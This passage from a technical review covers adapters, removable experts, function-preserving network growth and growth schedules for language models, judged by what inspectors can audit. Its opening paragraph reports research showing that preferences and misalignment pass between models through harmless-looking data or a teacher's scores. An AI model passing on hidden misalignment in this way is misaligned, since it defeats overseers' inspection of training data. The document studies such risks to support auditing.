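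Inspecting the training examples isn't always enough either. Askin and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model came to prefer owls after being trained on number sequences written by another model that preferred them. Misalignment can also pass between models through examples that look harmless. Askin and colleagues found that it passed even when the student model wrote all the text itself and the misaligned teacher only scored its words.

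### Do adapters forget less?

Besides gaining unwanted behaviour, as in broad misalignment, a model can lose wanted behaviour, and the evidence is mixed on whether adapters prevent this. The most favourable result comes from *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), which trained BERT, a fairly small language model from 2018, on several tasks in turn. Average forgetting on earlier tasks was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. However, the LoRA model also ended with lower average accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%, so it had learned less from the training.

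That trade-off may explain much of the difference. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared the two methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model at a point where both had learned about equally well. Of the medical exam questions the model had previously answered correctly, it got 46.5% wrong after full fine-tuning and 50.4% wrong after LoRA. Results on three other question sets were also close. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also found comparable forgetting, and suggests that LoRA's advantage may appear only when the new task is very different from what the model already does.

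LoRA can even harm old behaviour more than full fine-tuning does. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), full fine-tuning on clinical guidelines lowered a model's scores on unrelated tests by an average of between 1.9 and 4.7 points, and LoRA lowered them further. The LoRA models lost 11 and 14 points on an instruction-following test. The study links this to earlier evidence that LoRA can add strong new directions to a weight matrix that are almost unrelated to the original ones.

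The amount of forgetting also depends on the kind of adapter. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) compared six kinds, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. Plain LoRA limited forgetting most consistently, and methods with similar scores on the new task could differ considerably in how much they forgot. Li and colleagues also reviewed 64 papers that introduced adapter methods. Only nine clearly documented repeated runs of both the new method and its main rival, so small differences in this literature deserve little weight.

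*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reduced forgetting by penalising certain changes while teaching a model mathematics. The model kept up to 4 percentage points more of its earlier ability than with plain LoRA, but scored 0.8 points lower in mathematics.

For an inspector, the clearest advantage of an adapter, ahead of reduced forgetting, is that removing it restores the original model exactly. This works only if the original weights are still available, so a developer who merges the adapter and discards the old copy loses the advantage.

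### Parts that can be removed

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to much larger parts. It is designed to let organisations contribute to a language model without sharing their data, and withdraw later. Each organisation starts with the same public model of seven billion parameters. It adds one new expert to every block and trains these experts on its own data, alongside a frozen copy of the public model's feedforward layers. The attention layers are also frozen, so every organisation's experts learn to work with the same frozen layers.

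The router also comes in separate pieces. Each expert i has its own list of numbers, rᵢ, and its score for a token x is rᵢ·x. Because no organisation needs to know another's list, the developers can build the complete router by stacking them. To remove an expert, they delete it and its list. Nothing else changes, so the remaining model is the same as if the expert had never joined.

Training the experts alongside a frozen copy of a shared model raised the average score from 38.8 to 46.7 in a version with four experts and no further tuning. A model trained on all the data together, with about twice the computation, scored 51.5.

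Shi and colleagues tested withdrawal by removing the expert trained on news. The model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same on other tasks. Those tasks changed slightly because the news expert had contributed a little to them, and removing it changed the other experts' shares. An optional last step, which tunes the whole router on public data, raised the four-expert average to 47.8. But this step adjusts all the lists together, so deleting an expert afterwards no longer recovers exactly the model that would have existed without it.

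Developers can remove an expert exactly, even if the experts have changed shared weights, provided that they combined the experts' versions of those weights reversibly. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) gives simple averaging as an example. If three experts have values of 2, 4 and 9 for the same shared weight, the combined model uses 5. Removing the third expert gives (3 × 5 − 9)/2 = 3, the average of the other two.

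FlexOlmo covers only the first long stage of training, in which a model mostly acquires knowledge. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to the later stages that shape a model's behaviour, and reports that freezing the shared layers no longer worked. An expert for using software tools scored 20.3 when the input and output layers were frozen and 46.4 when they could change. The paper's method, BAR, therefore unfreezes more of the shared layers as training proceeds and averages the different versions at the end. It also keeps a frozen copy of the original model's feedforward layers, which is meant to preserve the model's existing abilities. The table gives some of the scores as experts were added one at a time.

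| Model | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 51.3 |
| With mathematics expert | 43.4 | 57.9 | 20.2 | 69.5 |
| With code expert | 38.5 | 58.5 | 48.1 | 72.4 |
| With tool-use expert | 40.6 | 56.5 | 48.3 | 74.9 |
| With safety expert | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 94.0 |

Morrison and colleagues conclude that the experts do not interfere with one another, which is largely true of mathematics and code. Scores in both stay within about two points once their experts are in place, and replacing the mathematics expert with a better one changed no other score by more than 1.1 points. But the chat score fell by ten points despite the frozen copy. Retraining the whole model on the new data also lowered it, by five to six points, so the data probably explain part of the drop.

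Adding the mathematics expert raised the safety score by 18 points, before any safety expert had been added. This was probably because its training included general instruction-following examples, as a mathematics expert trained without them scored only 43.2 on safety. Nobody could have predicted this improvement from the expert's label.

Separate routes avoid these side effects. *MoTE* (2026), a video-understanding model, gives each task its own route and trains only the newest one. Accuracy on earlier tasks stayed the same each time the developers added or removed an expert. The finished model averaged 61.0%, against 62.9% for one trained on all the tasks together, a modest loss of accuracy from freezing. As with progressive networks, the task has to be identified for the model to use the right route.

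### When does an audit of a part cover the whole?

Whether an audit finding still holds after new parts are added depends on what it claimed. A finding about what a part computes, such as "this unit detects petals", stays true if the part and everything that feeds into it are frozen, including the averages used for normalisation. FlexOlmo's first attention layer meets this condition, but the later ones do not, because new experts change their inputs.

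A finding about how the whole system behaves stays exactly true if the inputs it covers follow a path that new parts can't affect and the rule that chooses the path is also fixed. A company could arrange this for separate coding and customer service products, but not for a general assistant, because a single request may involve several tasks.

Even when new parts affect the old path, a decision stays the same if their combined effect is too small to reverse it. Relying on this is practical for a network with a single output and a wide margin. It is less practical for a language model, which picks from tens of thousands of tokens, often with two nearly tied. Each token it picks becomes part of the input for the next, so a tiny change in one probability can lead to a completely different answer.

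A finding that the parts lack some ability is the hardest kind to carry over to the combined model. FlexOlmo's eight-part model scored 30.9 on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, while the best of the individual models it was built from scored 27.0. An inspector who tested every part and found that none could do some dangerous task would still not know whether the combined model could.

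In these cases, the whole system needs testing again after each addition. Removable parts make that easier, because inspectors can run the same inputs with and without the new part and focus on the answers that differ. If inspectors find a serious problem, developers can remove the part during the investigation.

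## Can a network be enlarged without changing what it computes?

Adding new parts can change a network's old behaviour, but it doesn't have to do so straight away. In function-preserving growth, the old network f with weights θ and the enlarged network F with weights θ′ start out computing the same function:

F(x; θ′) = f(x; θ) for every x

There are several ways to achieve this, and they lead to different networks once training resumes.

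### Splitting 0.8 into 0.4 and 0.4

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, widened layers by copying units. Suppose a unit outputs h and has an outgoing weight of 0.8. A copy with the same incoming weights also outputs h, so the two can share the old outgoing weight:

0.8h = 0.4h + 0.4h

The next layer receives the same sum as before. With k copies, each gets 1/k of the old weight.

Exact copies of a unit, however, also receive the same gradients. Let g be the error signal at the unit that both copies feed into, and let h be the output of each copy. The gradient on a copy's outgoing weight v is g·h, and the gradient on its incoming weight from an input x is g·v·s·x, where s is the slope of the activation function. These values are the same for both copies, so the copies stay identical throughout training and the extra unit doesn't let the layer compute anything new.

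Splitting the weight unevenly, for example into 0.5 and 0.3, avoids this. The output is still 0.8h, but the incoming weights now have different gradients. The table shows one training step with an input of 1, an incoming weight of 1, a target of 1.3 and a step size of 0.1. The output starts at 0.8 in all three cases, so with a squared-error loss the error signal is 2(0.8 − 1.3) = −1.

| Network | Incoming weights afterwards | Outgoing weights afterwards | Output afterwards |
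|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 1.08 | 0.9 | 0.972 |
| Two equal copies | 1.04 and 1.04 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.040 |
| Two uneven copies | 1.05 and 1.03 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.042 |

After the step, the single unit and the equal copies no longer compute the same function. *The neuron addition problem* (Davey, Rudkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), the survey behind The Growing Wiki, warns that function-preserving growth leaves the output unchanged "but not its gradient".

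*Net2Net* makes the copies differ by adding a little random noise to the weights of all but the first, so the enlarged network only approximately computes what the original did. The noise is unnecessary if training uses dropout, because dropout switches the copies off at different times.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Inception, an image classifier, using the ImageNet collection. They trained a narrow version, in which most layers had about 30% of the usual parameters, and then widened it to the standard size. The widened network reached the same final accuracy as a standard network trained from random weights, in less time. A developer who already has the small network saves the most time.

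### A layer that does nothing yet

To add depth, *Net2Net* inserts a layer whose weight matrix is the identity, so each new unit copies one unit from the layer below. If that layer uses ReLU, its outputs are never negative, so a second ReLU leaves them unchanged. This doesn't work with a sigmoid, which would turn an output of 0.5 into 0.62. If the new layer uses batch normalisation, the developer has to run training data through the network and set the layer's scale and offset to cancel the normalisation.

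An identity matrix is almost entirely zeros. At 512 by 512, it has 512 ones among 262,144 entries. According to *Review of Literature on Growing Neural Networks*, Wei and colleagues considered this a weakness in their 2016 work on network morphism. They preferred to factorise an existing matrix W into two dense ones:

W = AB, with A random and B = A⁻¹W

The activation function between the two new layers starts as a straight line, so together the layers compute exactly what W did. Training can then bend the line. The Growing Wiki's *Network Morphism* notes that this reportedly gave higher accuracy on two sets of small images than adding identity layers or training from scratch. The evidence for widening layers was weaker because it came from a single run with no comparison to training from scratch.

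Residual connections make adding depth easier. A new residual block computes

y = x + Vσ(Ux)

where U and V are weight matrices and σ is the activation function. If V starts at zero, y equals x whatever σ is. In a transformer block, this means setting the last matrix of the attention layer and of the feedforward layer to zero. At the first training step, V has a useful gradient but U has none, because the error signal reaches U only through V. U starts to learn at the second step. If both matrices started at zero and σ(0) were zero, neither would ever change.

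### The neuron addition problem

Zeros and copies keep the output the same, but they don't determine which features the new units should compute. Davey and colleagues call the choice of new weights the neuron addition problem. Let h(x) be the outputs of the layer below the new units, Ψ their incoming weights and Ω their outgoing weights. The new units change what the next layer receives by

δ(x) = Ωσ(Ψh(x))

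Growth preserves the function if δ is zero for every input. A developer could instead choose Ψ and Ω to make δ match, as closely as possible, the changes in the next layer's input that would reduce the loss fastest. Backpropagation computes these changes for each example. The survey compares this method to boosting, except that each correction usually happens inside the network.

Finding the best match is generally NP-hard, and it may not be worth the effort. The desired changes are themselves only a linear approximation, and matching them exactly could take too many units. Practical methods therefore pursue simpler objectives:

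| Method | Starting weights | Objective | Output at the growth step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random in, zero out | Random Ψ, zero Ω | Keep the output unchanged | Unchanged |
| Steepest-descent splitting | Two slightly shifted copies, each with half the outgoing weight | Largest fall in loss from a small split | Almost unchanged |
| GradMax | Zero Ψ, calculated Ω | Largest gradient on Ψ | Unchanged |
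| TINY | Calculated Ψ and Ω | Best fit to the changes that existing weights can't make | Changes, unless scaled to zero |

### Which way to split?

Wynne-Jones had already split units along a direction calculated from the training data. Liu, Wu and Wang (2019), in *Splitting Steepest Descent for Growing Neural Architectures*, derived the best direction for a small split. They replace a unit with incoming weights θ by two copies, at θ + εv and θ − εv, each with half the outgoing weight. The average of the two copies' outputs is approximately

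σ(θ) + ½ε² vᵀ∇²σ(θ)v

Here σ(θ) is the unit's output and ∇²σ(θ) measures how that output curves as the weights change. The terms in ε cancel because the copies move in opposite directions. If the output curves downwards along v, the copies' average output is lower than the original, which helps on examples where the original output was too high.

The splitting matrix Q is this curvature weighted by how strongly the loss responds to the unit, averaged over the data. Splitting the unit changes the loss by about ½ε²vᵀQv, so the best v is the eigenvector of Q with the lowest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is positive, no small split can reduce the loss. Liu and colleagues also proved that two equal copies are enough. They proved too that the gains from splitting different units add up, so the algorithm can rank all the units and split only the most promising.

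An ordinary training step reduces the loss in proportion to ε, but a split reduces it only in proportion to ε². Liu and colleagues therefore split only when ordinary training has stopped making progress.

### Starting with a large gradient

*GradMax* (Evci, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2022) chooses the weights of new units so that they learn quickly. It sets the incoming weights to zero, so the new units output nothing at first. The outgoing weights determine how much error signal reaches the incoming ones, and GradMax makes that signal as strong as possible for a given size of outgoing weights.

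Let M be the average product of the error signals in the next layer and the features below the new units. A new unit with outgoing weights a has the gradient aᵀM on its incoming weights. Suppose that, with two features and two units in the next layer, M has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If a has length 1, the squared length of the gradient is 9 for a = (1, 0), 1 for a = (0, 1), and 5 on average over random directions. GradMax picks (1, 0), which gives the largest gradient. In general, it finds a with the singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the directions in which a matrix has the most effect.

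Evci and colleagues grew several image networks from a quarter of their final width and trained every network for the same number of steps. "Firefly" is a simplified version of a method that trains new units to reduce the loss immediately. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Network and data | Small, never grown | Random | Firefly | GradMax | Full size throughout |
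|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 89.9 | 90.6 | 90.8 | 91.1 | 92.9 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 63.7 | 66.7 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 69.3 |
| MobileNet, ImageNet | 55.0 | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 | 70.8 |

GradMax performed best among the growing methods each time, though only narrowly on CIFAR-100. It always did worse than the full-size network, which used more computation. These experiments used tiny random weights in place of exact zeros. Larger weights, which disturb the network's output more, reduced the final accuracy, so preserving the output also mattered.

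In another test on CIFAR-10, Evci and colleagues set the outgoing weights to zero instead of the incoming ones. Accuracy with random growth rose from 90.6% to 92.1%, and a version of GradMax adapted to this arrangement reached 92.4%. Accuracy depended more on which set of weights started at zero than on how carefully they chose the other set. With batch normalisation, the choice made almost no difference.

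### What the old weights cannot express

GradMax can add a unit that does something the existing weights could have learned to do. Verbockhaven, Rudkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Growing Tiny Networks*, criticise it for ignoring this redundancy. Their method, TINY, first works out how much of the desired change the existing weights can produce, then fits new units only to the remainder, which they call the expressivity bottleneck.

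Suppose a readout receives only x₁, x₂ and a bias, and its output should change by 0, 2, 2 and 0 for the input pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11. Raising the bias can add 1 to every output. That leaves a change of −1, 1, 1 and −1, which is the exclusive-or pattern, and no weights on x₁ and x₂ can produce any part of it.

If G is the table of remainders over all the examples, and H contains the features below the new units, The Growing Wiki's *Tiny* gives the objective as

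minimise ‖G − HΨᵀΩᵀ‖²

This has an exact solution because TINY treats the activation function as a straight line near zero. But this approximation would prevent TINY from finding a useful unit in the example just given, because no linear function of x₁ and x₂ can produce the remainder either, although a single AND unit would fix the problem.

### Training after the growth step

A good starting point is only part of what makes growth work. In *Accelerated Training via Incrementally Growing Neural Networks*, Yuan, Savarese and Maire (2023) add new units in identical pairs whose outgoing weights are +Z and −Z, so their contributions cancel, and then add a little noise to make the paired units differ. They also rescale the weights as the network widens and give parts added at different times their own step sizes, since those parts have trained for different lengths of time.

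On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 grown this way reached 78.1% accuracy, against 76.5% for Net2Net on the same growth schedule. The full-size network reached 78.4%, but both growing methods used 53% as much computation. Both methods nearly preserve the network's function each time they enlarge it, so the difference in their accuracy comes mostly from how the network trains afterwards.

Preserving the network's computation exactly can hinder growth. In *Growing Networks with Autonomous Pruning*, De Lambilly and Duffner combine growth with a penalty on every connection in use. They first set the weights from new units to old ones to zero, but training then removed all the new units because they added to the penalty without yet helping the network. Setting these weights randomly fixed this, because it disturbed the old units enough that training had to make the new ones useful.

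### New units that never switch on

A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every training example has no gradient, so it cannot recover as long as its inputs stay the same. Chatzis, Kordonis and colleagues (2025), in *Shared-Weights Extender and Gradient Voting for Neural Network Expansion*, measured how often this happens to new units. They trained networks with one hidden layer until they settled, doubled the number of hidden units, and trained for five more epochs. The table gives the percentage of new units that were inactive after those five epochs. FashionMNIST is a dataset of small pictures of clothing.

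| Hidden units | MNIST: random | MNIST: Firefly | FashionMNIST: random | FashionMNIST: Firefly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 | 81.7 | 6.7 | 43.3 | 23.3 |
| 40 to 80 | 93.2 | 65.8 | 46.7 | 38.3 |
| 60 to 120 | 92.8 | 83.3 | 52.2 | 42.8 |

When Chatzis and colleagues doubled a layer from 40 to 80 units on MNIST using random weights, fewer than three of the 40 new units were active on average. The number of added parameters can therefore greatly overstate how much a growth step has added. An inspector still cannot ignore the inactive units, because they are known to be inactive only on the data the researchers checked, and an unusual input might activate one.

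The Shared-Weights Extender reduced the figure to zero in all six cases. It briefly lets each old unit transfer a small, trainable part of its incoming weights to the new unit, then makes the transfer permanent. New units therefore start close to features the network already uses. But the transfer also changes the old units, so an inspector would have to examine them again.

The effect on accuracy was mixed. With one growing hidden layer, the method scored 84.8% on FashionMNIST, against 85.8% for a fixed network of the final size. On CIFAR-100 it scored 59.6% against 53.9%. Chatzis and colleagues used a single untuned learning rate throughout, so the fixed networks might have scored higher with tuning.

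### The same architecture from scratch

A grown network can differ from an ordinary one in both its architecture and its training history. *ROOTS* separates the two by growing a network, then resetting all its weights and training the same architecture from scratch. It adds units once per epoch for 100 epochs, then trains for another 100. At the start of each epoch, it resets any units that have become inactive.

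The grown networks averaged 92.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the retrained ones 92.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of images, the grown networks scored higher, at 67.4% to 67.1%. Results varied between runs by up to about 0.4 points, so neither difference means much on its own. Jin, Chang and colleagues, who developed ROOTS, suggest that better starting weights might close the remaining gap. Older growing methods could have avoided most of their loss in quality, on these tasks at least.

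They also doubt that anyone can judge a new unit well when it first appears, because its value depends on how training changes it. ROOTS therefore evaluates existing units instead.

### Refusing to grow

A growing algorithm can also test an addition and reject it. In *Neuron-Level Architecture Growth*, Mounir, Douka and colleagues (2026) did this with networks that use scalp recordings of brain activity (EEG) to identify which movement a person is imagining. Every five epochs, a method based on TINY proposes new units, and the algorithm tries them at 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 times their calculated strength. If zero gives the lowest loss, the algorithm discards the units and leaves the network unchanged.

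Mounir and colleagues compared three growing networks with fixed-size versions on 12 datasets. The scores below come from training and testing within one recording session.

| Network | Additions skipped | Change in score against the fixed-size network |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 74.9% | +2.9 points |
| SCCNet | 3.5% | +0.4 points |
| Deep | 0.7% | −4.0 points |

The shallow network also needed only 57% as many parameters as its fixed-size version. Mounir and colleagues suggest that growth helps when the method can separate good additions from bad ones. Three networks are too few to establish this, and the deep one differed in design from the network they compared it with. Most sessions had too little data to hold any back, so the algorithm often tested new units on the same examples it had used to create them.

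Their measurements of individual growth steps are more useful for auditing. For the shallow network, the predicted gain from a typical growth step was about 1/4,000 of the gain from one ordinary epoch of training. For all three networks, the loss on held-out data averaged about the same one epoch before a growth step as one epoch after it, so any benefit has to come from the training that follows.

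### What exact preservation gives an auditor

Function-preserving growth lets an auditor be certain that the enlarged network matches the old one on every input, which testing can rarely establish. If the old weights are unchanged and all the new outgoing weights are zero, the two networks must behave identically. The auditor can check both conditions by comparing two files, without running any behavioural tests. Copied units take slightly longer to check, and if the developer has added noise to make them differ, the guarantee is only approximate.

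The enlarged network is guaranteed to compute the same thing as the original only until the next gradient step. *Net2Net* describes training all the weights after growth as always "safe", but this means only that the new units don't send harmful gradients to the old ones. A step that lowers the average loss can still make particular answers worse. Even the first step may depend on more than the weights, because Adam and similar methods also use running averages of past gradients. *NORACL* (2026), a method for learning tasks in sequence, resets these averages after each growth step, while Yuan and colleagues keep them. The same enlarged network could therefore change differently depending on whether the averages are reset.

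To help protect old behaviour during later training, NORACL also penalises changes to the old weights that mattered for earlier tasks, while letting the new weights learn at full speed. This makes overwriting less likely but doesn't rule it out, because training can still change the old weights if the gain is large enough to outweigh the penalty. The new units' outgoing weights carry no penalty, so the new units can also override the old units' effect on the output, as in the example of the flagged message.

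To avoid testing after every gradient step, a developer would have to freeze the old weights and cap the new units' combined effect on the output below the margin of any decision that must not change. The cap also limits how much the new units can improve the network. If they can move the output by at most 0.5 and the old network wrongly scores a dangerous message at −1, they cannot correct the error, so the developer has to raise the cap and test the old behaviour again.

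## How does the timing of growth affect large language models?

Function-preserving growth keeps a model's outputs the same when it is enlarged, but the model's final quality depends on the training before and after. A language model's growth schedule has to set the size of the first model, the number, size and timing of the growth steps, and the learning rate after each one, which controls how far each gradient step moves the weights. These choices determine how often an inspector can examine the model and how much it will have changed since the last inspection.

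### Where the savings come from

By a standard approximation, training a transformer takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters that trains on 300 billion tokens needs about 1.26 × 10²² operations. Suppose its developer trains it on the first half of the tokens at half its depth. Leaving aside the input numbers and the readout, which don't shrink with depth, the cost is

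6 × (3.5 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹¹) + 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 0.95 × 10²²

or 25% less. In general, training on a share f of the tokens at a fraction s of the final size saves f(1 − s) of the computation.

With several growth steps, the developer also has to divide the training between the stages. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) gives a formula for dividing T training steps among k stages:

Tᵢ = T × i^α / (1^α + 2^α + … + k^α)

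A higher α gives more of the training to the later, larger stages. With α = 1, a 24-layer model that grows four layers at a time has six stages, which get 1/21, 2/21 and so on up to 6/21 of the training. Training the layers this way takes 72% of the usual computation.

These calculations assume that the grown model ends up as good as one trained at full size throughout. The savings shrink or disappear if the model learns more slowly after growing, and can be much larger than the formula gives if it learns faster.

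### Stacking a model on itself

In 2019, Linyuan Gong and colleagues sped up BERT training with progressive stacking. They trained a shallow model, put a copy of its layers on top, trained the deeper model, and repeated this until the model reached full depth. Sheng Shen and colleagues followed in 2022 with staged training, which could also widen the layers. They wanted each enlarged model to keep learning as fast as a model that had been that size from the start.

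Du, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Stacking Your Transformers*, tested such methods on the kind of model now in general use. They trained models of 400 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, enlarged them to 1.1 billion parameters, and trained them on another 97.5 billion tokens. They compared four ways of setting the new weights, both for adding layers and for widening them. The table gives the speed-up over ordinary training, where 50% means that ordinary training needs 50% more computation to reach the same loss.

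| New weights | Adding layers | Widening layers |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of old weights | 49.1% | −0.7% |
| Calculated from old weights by a learned rule | 48.6% | −15.4% |
| Zeros | 46.6% | −17.9% |
| Random | −25.7% | −13.8% |

Copying whole layers worked best, although it changes the model's output at the growth step. No widening method beat ordinary training. The Growing Wiki says that its theory of how to add units doesn't predict this difference between depth and width. It also cites an earlier experiment on BERT in which expanding depth, width and the length of the training texts together gave a speed-up of 74% to 82%, so widening may still help when combined with other changes.

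Du and colleagues then trained a model with a quarter of the final number of layers on 10 billion tokens, stacked four copies of it to make a 7-billion-parameter model, and continued training. The grown model matched the loss of an ordinary model trained on 300 billion tokens, using only as much computation as the ordinary model needs for 194 billion. This is a speed-up of 54.6%, or a 35% saving in computation.

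Very little of that saving came from the early steps using less compute. Training on 10 billion tokens at a quarter of the size takes as much compute as training on 2.5 billion at full size, which accounts for only 7.5 billion of the 106 billion tokens saved. The rest came from faster learning after the growth step, so the stacked layers were mainly valuable as a starting point.

The speed-up from growth may shrink in longer runs. For a model with 410 million parameters, it fell from 53% after 400 billion tokens to 31% after 700 billion. Du and colleagues fitted a curve to the difference in loss and predicted that growth would still help after 8 trillion tokens, more than ten times as far as their data went. They also had to stop their runs before the learning rate had finished its planned decline, so the gap at the end of a full run might have been different.

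### How long to train the small model

Du and colleagues also varied how long the small model trained before it grew. Stacking untrained layers was no better than ordinary training, but a small model that had seen a billion tokens already gave a clear benefit. From experiments with up to 3 billion parameters, they derived a formula for the best number of tokens d before growth:

log₁₀ d = 0.88 log₁₀ N + 163.27 / log₁₀ C − 5.74

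For the 7-billion-parameter model and the 1.26 × 10²² operations in the example above, d is about 20 billion tokens, or 7% of the training data. With ten times as much computation, d falls to about 10 billion. Under this formula, the model should grow early, and even earlier in a longer run.

A later study suggests why waiting can hurt. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, trained small models for different lengths of time and then either enlarged them or trained them on new kinds of text. They fitted the final loss to

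L = A D₁^(−α₁) D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

D₁ is the number of tokens before growth and D₂ the number after it. E is the loss that no amount of training removes, and the other letters stand for positive constants. A larger D₁ gives the enlarged model a better start, but it moves the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, so the model gains less from each further token. If the exponent changed from −0.20 to −0.15, for example, ten times as many tokens would cut the loss above E by 29% instead of 37%. When Liew and Kato grew a model from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, growth worked better than ordinary training in short runs but worse in long ones.

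The formula also implies that a model trained less before growth should eventually overtake one trained more. Liew and Kato looked for this crossover in very long runs but could not confirm it, because random variation hid any difference. They did see a clear slowdown. Models trained longer before growth also had larger gradients afterward, which may make them harder to train further.

### Warm starts and lost plasticity

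Similar problems occur in networks that never grow. Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams showed in 2020 that a network trained first on part of its data and then on all of it can do worse on new examples than one trained on all the data from random weights. Their remedy for this warm-start penalty, "shrink and perturb", multiplies all the weights by a number below one and adds random noise before training continues.

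Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on longer series of tasks, most prominently in a 2024 paper. The networks gradually lost the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Resetting a small share of the least useful units during training prevented much of the loss. Both this remedy and the earlier one alter or erase parts that an inspector may already have examined.

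In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) widened language models of up to 1.2 billion parameters by shrinking the old weights to 0.4 times their value, filling the new positions with zeros, and adding noise to all the weights. This disrupted what the old model computed, but the enlarged model returned to the old model's loss within a few steps. It then learned faster than a model widened by Net2Net's function-preserving method.

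They also found that when a small model is grown beyond a certain multiple of its size, it does no better than a model trained from scratch. Doubling the size was the most reliable choice, and growth helped most in runs of 20 or fewer tokens per parameter. Developers now often train for much longer. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, for instance, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

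Du and colleagues still saw a benefit at about 1,700 tokens per parameter, but they added layers, while Mallik and colleagues only widened existing ones. This may explain why their results differ, since widening didn't help in Du and colleagues' experiments either.

### Growing in the last fifth of training

The most extreme schedule keeps the model tiny for most of its training. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (Bu, 2025) began with a language model with no transformer layers, only a readout and the numbers that represent each token. After 80% of the training, it added all 60 layers with random weights, growing the model from 0.15 to 7 billion parameters. The final loss was within 0.2% of that of a model trained at full size throughout. By the formula f(1 − s), the saving is 0.8 × 0.98, or 78%.

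The last fifth of training would not have been enough by itself. Bu trained a full-size model from scratch for only that long, and its loss was clearly higher.

How late in training a model can be grown depends heavily on the learning rate schedule. A cosine schedule lowers the rate smoothly from its peak until the end of the run. A warmup-stable-decay schedule raises the rate briefly, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it at the end. In Bu's tests on a 12-layer language model, growth worked until about 80% of the way through training with the warmup-stable-decay schedule, but failed from about halfway with the cosine schedule.

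Bu's analysis gives an approximate formula for how much worse the grown model ends up:

gap ≈ p (L_small − L_large) + (‖x_new − x*‖² − ‖x_random − x*‖²) / 2S

L_small and L_large are the lowest losses the small and large models can reach. S is the sum of the learning rates over the whole run, and p is the share of S that comes before growth. The last term compares two starting points for the new layers, x_new and an ordinary random start, by their distance from the best weights x*. It is zero if the new layers start at random and negative if copying gives them a better start.

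With Bu's schedules, p is about 81% for growth halfway through a cosine run and 84% for growth four fifths of the way through a warmup-stable-decay run. The two limits are therefore almost the same when measured by p, even though they fall at very different points in training. The derivation assumes a convex loss (one with no local minimum worse than the best one), which neural networks don't have, but the agreement suggests that it still partly applies to them.

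There are reasons to be careful with the 78%. Bu's training text, OpenWebText, has only about 9 billion tokens. At the batch size implied for the 12-layer model, a run of 600,000 steps would go through it more than 30 times, and small and large models might converge more easily on repeated text. Du and colleagues, who grew their models much earlier in training and used a different learning rate schedule, found that starting from one layer was worse than ordinary training.

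This schedule is close to the worst possible for auditing. It adds all 60 layers, untrained, in one step near the end, so an inspector who had examined the model up to that point would have seen almost none of the finished network.

### Equal loss, different abilities

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) used smaller steps in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, growing models four layers at a time by copying layers from the middle and inserting the copies there. An existing method, MIDAS, copies a fixed block of four layers, while their variant, LIDAS, copies the four layers nearest the centre. These are the results for models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens. Higher is better for every measure except loss.

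| Test | Ordinary | MIDAS | LIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on new text | 1.96 | 1.97 | 1.96 |
| Factual questions, answered from memory | 18.6 | 18.5 | 19.1 |
| Mathematical word problems | 13.8 | 16.1 | 18.6 |
| Simple reasoning tasks | 34.8 | 40.9 | 47.3 |
| Word problems after extra mathematics training | 23.3 | 24.0 | 24.6 |
| Reasoning tasks after extra mathematics training | 42.8 | 55.5 | 53.0 |

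The grown models predicted text no better than the ordinary one but did much better on the reasoning tasks, which include keeping track of the values of variables. Their advantage on word problems nearly vanished after extra training on mathematics. At 360 million parameters, MIDAS started out slightly worse than ordinary training on the reasoning tasks. Training was 29% faster, taking about 22% less time.

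The grown models also used their layers differently. In one reasoning task, the ordinary model had almost reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers therefore did more damage to the grown models. But when Kapl and colleagues swapped whole blocks of middle layers, it did less damage to the grown models, probably because those blocks began as copies of one another.

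This complicates the idea that growth steps have predictable effects, because a developer who predicted these models' loss perfectly would still have missed a difference of up to 12 points in reasoning scores.

Singh, Band and Adeli (2026), in *Curriculum-Guided Layer Scaling for Language Model Pretraining*, found that growth alone lowered test scores. At about 1.2 billion parameters, an ordinary model averaged 37.4% on five tests, while one that grew from 8 to 16 layers averaged 34.2% and their version of MIDAS averaged 33.6%. When they also made the training text harder at each growth step, moving from general to specialised documents, the grown model averaged 39.1%.

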